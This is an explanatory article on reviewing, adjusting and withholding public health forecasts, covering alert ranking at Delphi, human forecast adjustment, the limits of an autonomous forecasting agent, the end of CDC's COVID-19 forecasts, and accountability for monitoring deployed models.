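A safer design would let a system adapt only to data from weeks that have passed the input checks and agree with a second signal. The agency could also keep running an unadapted copy of the model and compare the two sets of forecasts to see how much adaptation has changed them. These restrictions would slow adaptation, however. When a new variant makes people sicker, admissions rise relative to emergency visits, and requiring the two signals to agree would delay a necessary correction to the model.

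## Human review and the decision to withhold a forecast

A phone call can sometimes explain in minutes a change in the data that a second signal would take weeks to clarify. When a state's reported flu admissions double, as in the earlier example, someone in the health department may already know that more hospitals began reporting on Monday, or that a laboratory has just cleared its holiday backlog. The model's inputs include neither fact. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes hospitalisations that rise sharply because of a new policy on how to record them. A model might need several days to adapt to such a change, but a reviewer who has read the policy can allow for it at once.

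Reviewers can also explain a real rise in visits. *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019) mentions a cluster of children who sought preventive treatment after exposure to a bat at summer camp. A forecast that extended this rise would have been wrong, because no illness was spreading.

The person who checks a model often lacks local knowledge of the data. In South Carolina, the staff entering measles cases could see the backlog that CDC's nowcast missed. Local knowledge can also mislead reviewers. A reviewer who has seen three holiday backlogs may dismiss a real January surge as another backlog.

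### 35,000 alerts a week

Coletta and Zhou, who worked at CDC, reported that the national version of ESSENCE, the outbreak detection software, generated about 35,000 statistical alerts each week. Some local versions generated as many as 5,000. Reviewing 35,000 alerts at five minutes each would occupy about 73 people full time. Practitioners often ignored the alerts altogether.

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it runs in enough places. Issues in Science and Technology's *Syndromic Surveillance* gives the hypothetical example of one system in each of about 3,000 American counties, each with only one false alarm every 1,000 days. Together, they produce three false alarms a day. If one county a week has a real outbreak and the system catches it, 21 of the week's 22 alarms are false. ESSENCE also splits each county's data by syndrome and age group, which multiplies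 the false alarms.

Delphi, the research group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects and redistributes surveillance data, turned off its alerts after trying stricter thresholds. Joshi (2024) explains in *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* that alerting on 1% of several million data points produced more than 10,000 alerts. The group tried 0.01% instead, but many data streams had only a few hundred past values. A one-in-10,000 event has a 3% chance of appearing even once in 300 values, so there were too few values to set the threshold. A single rule for all streams missed important events, and tuning hundreds of signals by hand was tedious.

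Coletta and Zhou tried ranking the alerts instead. Their criteria included the size of the count, the number of earlier alerts for the same county and syndrome, and the excess over the expected count, measured as

(observed − expected)² / expected

The top 5% of alerts averaged 27 visits a day against 17 expected, and the rest averaged 5 against 3. Squaring the excess and dividing by the expected count gives 5.9 for the top alerts and 1.3 for the rest. Follow-up of the 20 highest-ranked alerts found some clusters that local staff already knew about and some that they didn't. One cluster involved health care workers exposed to the bacterium that causes meningococcal disease. But ranking by the size of the count favours large counties, so a small county's outbreak may never reach the top 20.

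### Delphi's ranked list

By 2024 Delphi was receiving 3–4 million data points a day in 200,000–300,000 streams. Joshi, Townes and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams*, found that standard methods left 14,000 to 20,000 of these points tied for top priority. Such methods compare each point with its own stream's short history. On any day thousands of points are more extreme than anything in their streams' histories, so they all get the highest possible score.

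Their method, Outshines, compares points across streams:

1. For each new point, calculate how far it is from the expected value.
2. Group similar regions, such as counties that share a hospital system.
3. For each group, take the most extreme result on each day from two weeks before the date to two weeks after it, where later data exist.
4. Pool these daily maximums, and rank the new point by its position among them.

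With 369 groups and 28 days, the pool contains 10,332 values, while one stream's history has about 300, so ties are much less common. For the newest date, the pool is half as large because only the earlier two weeks of data exist. Streams that give extreme results every day also put large values into the pool, so an ordinary day in one of them no longer ranks near the top. Delphi's experts began using the method in April 2023 and reported finding outliers worth investigating 9.1 times faster than before.

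Delphi then built a full review system around the ranking. Reviewers work down the list, compare each stream with those of neighbouring and larger areas, and record the type and seriousness of each event they find. They can combine several events into one, as a reviewer did after repeated spikes in respiratory illness in several parts of Puerto Rico. They stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time. *Data Monitoring for Large Scale Public Health Data* (Joshi, 2025) reports that reviewers detected about 200 significant events a week among 15 million new data points. The system now analyses up to 5 million points a day, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026).

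### What "54 times faster" means

Delphi registered its evaluation plan, then tested the review system for three months. Reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as with the previous system and five times as many as with a bare ranked list (the 2025 paper's conclusion says six), so the ranking probably accounts for most of the gain.

The 54-fold gain compares a ranked list with manual browsing, although both papers' abstracts describe it as an improvement on alert-based methods. Delphi's reviewers had already abandoned alerts and were looking through charts by hand, guided by intuition and the news. They recorded one or two events per session and missed events in smaller regions. A well-tuned alert system might have done better than browsing.

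The trial was also small. Delphi had three data reviewers, two of whom belonged to the core team that developed the system. The reviewers used the old and new systems one after the other, so practice and changes in the data could explain some of the difference. The new system also made recording easier, which raises the number of events per minute even if nobody notices anything new. One reviewer had previously spent much of the time scrolling, sorting and documenting. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a 54-fold difference, and reviewers kept using the system although nobody required them to.

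The trial's bigger limitation is that it didn't measure what the reviewers missed. They made no corrections to their records during the three months, but that shows only that they didn't change their minds. The method looks for individual points far from what is expected, such as spikes, so a reviewer could work through the whole list every morning and miss a gradual decline. In the earlier example of home testing, reported cases fell by about 13% a week relative to infections for five weeks, and no single day would have stood out.

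A stronger trial would insert known faults, including gradual ones, into copies of real data streams. It would randomly assign each copy to a ranked list, alerts or manual inspection, and measure the share of faults found, the days taken to find them, the number of false reports and the time spent. With 40 faults per method, the trial could detect a difference between finding 50% and finding 80% of them, which would be about three standard errors. The trial should also run a forecasting model on the data before and after review, since the purpose of review is to improve forecasts.

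A trial that used only invented faults would underestimate the value of reviewers, because no policy memo or phone call could explain those faults. The trial should also replay real faults, such as England's missing COVID-19 cases, along with the documents available at the time.

### Adjusting a forecast by hand

Reviewers who find a problem may want to change the forecast. Companies have done this with sales forecasts for decades, so there is much more evidence from that field. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. There was only weak evidence that people made good use of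 information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

This is discouraging, because the main reason to have a reviewer is to bring in outside information. In public health, an upward adjustment may also count the same risk twice, as when a reviewer raises the forecast for safety and the hospital then plans for the upper end of the interval.

An agency can measure whether adjustments help only if it keeps the original forecast. Forecast value added is the error before the adjustment minus the error after it. Suppose a model predicts 20,000 admissions and a reviewer raises this to 24,000. If 26,000 people are admitted, the error falls from 6,000 to 2,000, so the forecast value added is 4,000. If 19,000 are admitted, the error rises from 1,000 to 5,000, so the forecast value added is −4,000. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for drug sales forecasting, recommends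 saving the baseline, machine, adjusted and published versions, and recording review time and the cases in which people rightly rejected a forecast. It warns against ranking reviewers by their results, because the best reviewers may get the hardest cases.

In epidemic forecasting, people have done about as well as models, though the studies are small. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing human adjustment of a model's output. Volunteers made weekly forecasts from May to August 2021. Some predicted cases and deaths directly, while others adjusted a model's estimate of Rt, which software then converted into forecasts of cases and deaths. The table gives the WIS of two-week-ahead forecasts relative to the European hub's ensemble, so values below 1 are better than the ensemble.

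| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| People forecasting directly | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| People adjusting Rt | 1.20 | 2.10 |

The volunteers who adjusted Rt could preview the cases that their changes implied but not the deaths, and they couldn't change the assumed share of cases that ended in death. Their 90% intervals for deaths contained the outcome only 46% of the time. Anyone who adjusts a model's inputs should be able to see every forecast that the adjustment changes. The adjusted case forecasts were slightly better than the hub's ensemble on a logarithmic scale. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found a similar contrast, in which a small and overconfident group of people beat the hub's ensemble on cases but not on deaths. The Rt study is limited because a median of 17 people took part each week and it compared their forecasts with the ensemble,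 not with the unadjusted model.

Human forecasts may help more with longer-range predictions. For *Chimeric Forecasting*, McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024) collected 696 human forecasts of the height and timing of the 2023–24 flu peak in ten states. They trained one model on hospital data alone and another on hospital data plus these forecasts. The combined model performed better at horizons beyond four weeks and worse at one to four weeks near the peak. The human forecasts lowered the number of people in the model who could still catch flu, so it predicted smaller peaks and missed the explosive growth in Texas. The hospital-only model tended to overshoot, and much of the long-range gain came from correcting this, so human forecasts might improve a better model less.

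McAndrew and colleagues argue that long-range forecasts matter more because most policies take over a month to put in place. That is true of a vaccination campaign, but a hospital calling in extra nurses needs a forecast for next week, and the human forecasts made those predictions worse.

### Trusting the output too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in fields such as aviation follow incorrect advice from automated systems and overlook problems that the systems fail to flag. Studies have also found it in medical diagnosis with AI. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

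A surveillance team could make either error. Reviewers may take a ranked list that shows nothing alarming as evidence that the data are sound, or approve a forecast of 20,000 because it looks like last year's. One safeguard is to add 20 randomly chosen streams to the list each day. Over 60 working days, reviewers would check 1,200 streams that the ranking hadn't selected. If 12 of them had faults, the list would be missing faults in about 1% of all streams, or 2,000 to 3,000 of Delphi's. Reviewers could also write down the range they expect before they see the model's forecast.

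### When an agent chooses the model and writes the report

Some new systems leave out human review. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous early warning platform that covers more than 50 infectious diseases. A language model plans the work, software collects official data, and the system produces a finished report with one of four risk levels. When there is enough past data, the system tests more than 30 forecasting models on the most recent weeks and uses the one with the lowest error. When there is little or none, the language model sets the risk level by reasoning about the available reports.

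EpiGuard's forecasts had about 10% lower error than the next-best system on Chinese data and 14% lower on American data. But choosing a model each time didn't always help. On the Chinese data, using a single model, Toto 2.0, throughout gave a scaled error of 1.34, slightly lower than EpiGuard's 1.38, although nobody could have known beforehand that Toto would do best.

The selection step is vulnerable to faulty data. Suppose a feed freezes at 100 cases and keeps attaching new dates to that number. After five weeks, a model that repeats the last value has no error over the four test weeks, so EpiGuard would choose it and forecast 100 again. Late reporting causes a subtler problem, because the test favours models that predict too few cases if the latest counts are incomplete.

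EpiGuard checks each report against the system's own evidence before publishing it. The checks confirm, for example, that a report with a forecast includes the data behind it, so a report based on the frozen feed would pass. When a report passes, EpiGuard counts the run as successful and saves its steps as a procedure for later use. A bad data source could therefore become part of the standard procedure for that disease and region.

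The workflow has no step at which a person approves the report. By contrast, Wei and colleagues note that local staff verify the signals from China's existing automated alert system. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes AI agents that carry out epidemic modelling studies and write the papers, but it leaves researchers responsible for auditing the simulations and reasoning. It warns that a plausible but flawed conclusion could lead officials to relax measures too early.

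A reviewer added to EpiGuard would again face a large volume of reports. The system rates a disease as "critical" if its latest count is in the top 10% of past counts, among other conditions. If counts behave as they did in the past, about five of 50 diseases will be critical in an average week and about 25 will be at one of the three raised levels. Flu would be critical for much of every winter. Reviewers would do better to approve each new or changed procedure, since one approval covers many later reports, and to read every report in which the language model set the risk level without a forecast.

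LLM agents may also take over the adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that manual adjustments can introduce bias, overreaction and undocumented changes. It proposes an agent that can make only certain kinds of revision and must support each with evidence. That would at least leave a record for a reviewer to check, but the agent could use only evidence that somebody had written down.

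### Options for a doubtful forecast

An agency that doubts a forecast has five options.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish unchanged | Review shows that the unusual data are real | The reviewer is wrong |
| Widen the intervals | The forecast may be wrong in either direction | The range is too wide to plan with |
| Add a label | The forecast is sound for some decisions but not others | Readers and programs ignore the label |
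| Use a baseline | The data are sound but the model is failing | The baseline misses turning points too |
| Withhold | The data are faulty and nothing can replace them | Users turn to a worse source |

Replacing a model with a simple baseline works only if the data are sound. If a fault removes half of last week's admissions from the data, a baseline that repeats last week's number carries the error into the forecast.

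A label on a forecast works best when it identifies the decisions it affects. In March 2023, for example, CDC warned against using its COVID-19 death forecasts to decide whether, or when, deaths might suddenly rise or fall. A hospital could still use them to plan for a steady week.

If an agency withholds a forecast, a hospital manager will probably plan for the same number of admissions as last week or look at another website. The agency therefore has to judge whether its doubtful forecast is worse than what people would use instead. If it does withhold the forecast, it should keep producing forecasts privately and scoring them. Otherwise it can't tell when the model has recovered, and its public record will make the model look better than it is because the worst weeks are missing.

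### The end of COVID-19 case forecasts

The COVID-19 hub and CDC withdrew their forecasts in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2021 | The hub cuts its case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two |
| 27 September 2021 | The hub cuts case forecasts to one week ahead and hospital forecasts from 28 days to 14 |
| December 2021 | CDC stops posting case forecasts |
| February 2022 | The month CDC gives for discontinuing case forecasts |
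| March 2023 | CDC stops releasing death forecasts |
| May 2024 | CDC pauses hospital forecasts |

Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who ran the hub, explained that they withdrew the longer forecasts in September because the intervals had repeatedly missed most outcomes for weeks in a row during rapid change, when people most needed the forecasts. The ensemble still beat the baseline on average at every horizon, so a rule based only on average accuracy would have kept them.

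The hub kept producing the longer forecasts for research but left them out of its regular publications. It also set a demanding condition for bringing them back. Meeting it would probably require evidence from both the rise and the fall of another wave, because these forecasts could look accurate for months and then fail.

CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) attributes the decision to end case forecasts altogether to a period of low reliability and to uncertainty about ascertainment, the share of cases that the data captured, as testing changed. Forecast scores could not have revealed the ascertainment problem.

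CDC's later withdrawals had less to do with accuracy. It described its death forecasts as among its most reliable even as it stopped them. A later version of CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* attributes the 2024 pause to the hub's decision to stop accepting submissions while it updated its infrastructure. A forecast's disappearance therefore doesn't show that it had failed, so agencies need to state why they withdrew it.

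### Rules written in advance

Reich and colleagues had no criteria in place before they suspended forecasts. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that a published forecast should never have more than three consecutive weeks in which the 95% intervals contain fewer than half of the outcomes. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had broken this rule, but that is weak support for it because they chose it after seeing which forecasts had failed. CDC applied its own criteria, which changed over time, so it might show forecasts for one week ahead in some weeks and for one to four weeks ahead in others.

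A rule like the hub's would be more useful if an agency adopted it before the season, but it would still be slow. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the fourth bad week comes about seven weeks after the agency issued the first bad forecast, and late reporting adds to the delay. Much of a wave could be over by then. For forecasts one week ahead, the delay is about four weeks. A stricter trigger, such as two bad weeks, would suspend forecasts sooner, but it would also suspend them after an ordinary turning point.

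CDC does have a written rule for its Rt estimates. It publishes no estimate for an area in any of these cases:

- The area had no emergency visits for the disease on more than 20% of days in the past eight weeks, which means at least 12 of 56 days.
- The number of reported visits has shown recent, sustained anomalies, for example because a data feed failed.
- The model fails reliability checks, which include a manual review of estimates that are unusually high or low, possibly unstable or unusually uncertain.

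For smaller problems, staff can drop the days with bad data or exclude certain hospitals. Areas that don't share data at the local level appear as "data unavailable".

Publishing the rule is good practice, and outsiders can easily check the condition about emergency visits. The other conditions require more judgement because CDC doesn't define "sustained" or "unusually high" on the page. Manual review that concentrates on extreme estimates also risks withholding accurate ones at the start of a serious outbreak.

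None of the conditions would reliably catch silent degradation. If a gradual fall in care-seeking hid the growth in infections, as falling ascertainment did in the earlier worked example, a reviewer would see plenty of visits, no outage and nothing unusual. CDC says it will add a note to the page if severity or care-seeking changes quickly, but that depends on someone noticing the change.

### Who is responsible for watching the model

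Research on health care AI suggests that often nobody is responsible for monitoring models after they are deployed. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all of them knew that models get worse over time, and most could describe a failure, but people had nearly always discovered these failures by chance. In one case, a hospital's laboratory system produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

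The interviewees tended to assign the job to someone else. A computer scientist doubted that researchers who build models should monitor them in use, and thought hospital IT departments were too busy with old software. A legal expert compared relying on doctors to catch errors with taking everyone off a soccer team except the goalkeeper. Owens and colleagues also argue that institutions have an incentive not to look, because they may avoid liability for harms they didn't know about. The study is small, relies on what people chose to report, and concerns care for individual patients. Still, surveillance work is similarly divided. Hospitals supply the counts, states correct them, universities and companies build the models, a hub combines the forecasts, and CDC publishes them. In 2021 the hub and CDC judged separately whether the same forecasts were good enough to show.

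Much of this falls outside federal oversight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI models that count as medical devices, but Owens and colleagues describe its jurisdiction over other health AI as limited. A model that forecasts a state's flu admissions doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so device rules are unlikely to apply. One interviewee suggested copying the federal rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA, which don't cover software that uses the laboratories' case counts. Under CLIA, each laboratory must check tests locally even if the FDA has approved them, appoint a director responsible for quality, and accept inspections.

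A health department could adopt the same arrangement without waiting for a law. It would name one person for each model, give that person the authority to withhold a forecast, and set a schedule of checks. Another interviewee proposed something like a car's service manual, with checks of drift and performance every three months. That interval is too long for flu, because a model could fail in November and stay unchecked until February. The department would also need to write down what its reviewers know, such as which hospitals report late after holidays. Interviewees described junior engineers who learned a system and then left for better-paid jobs, taking that knowledge with them.
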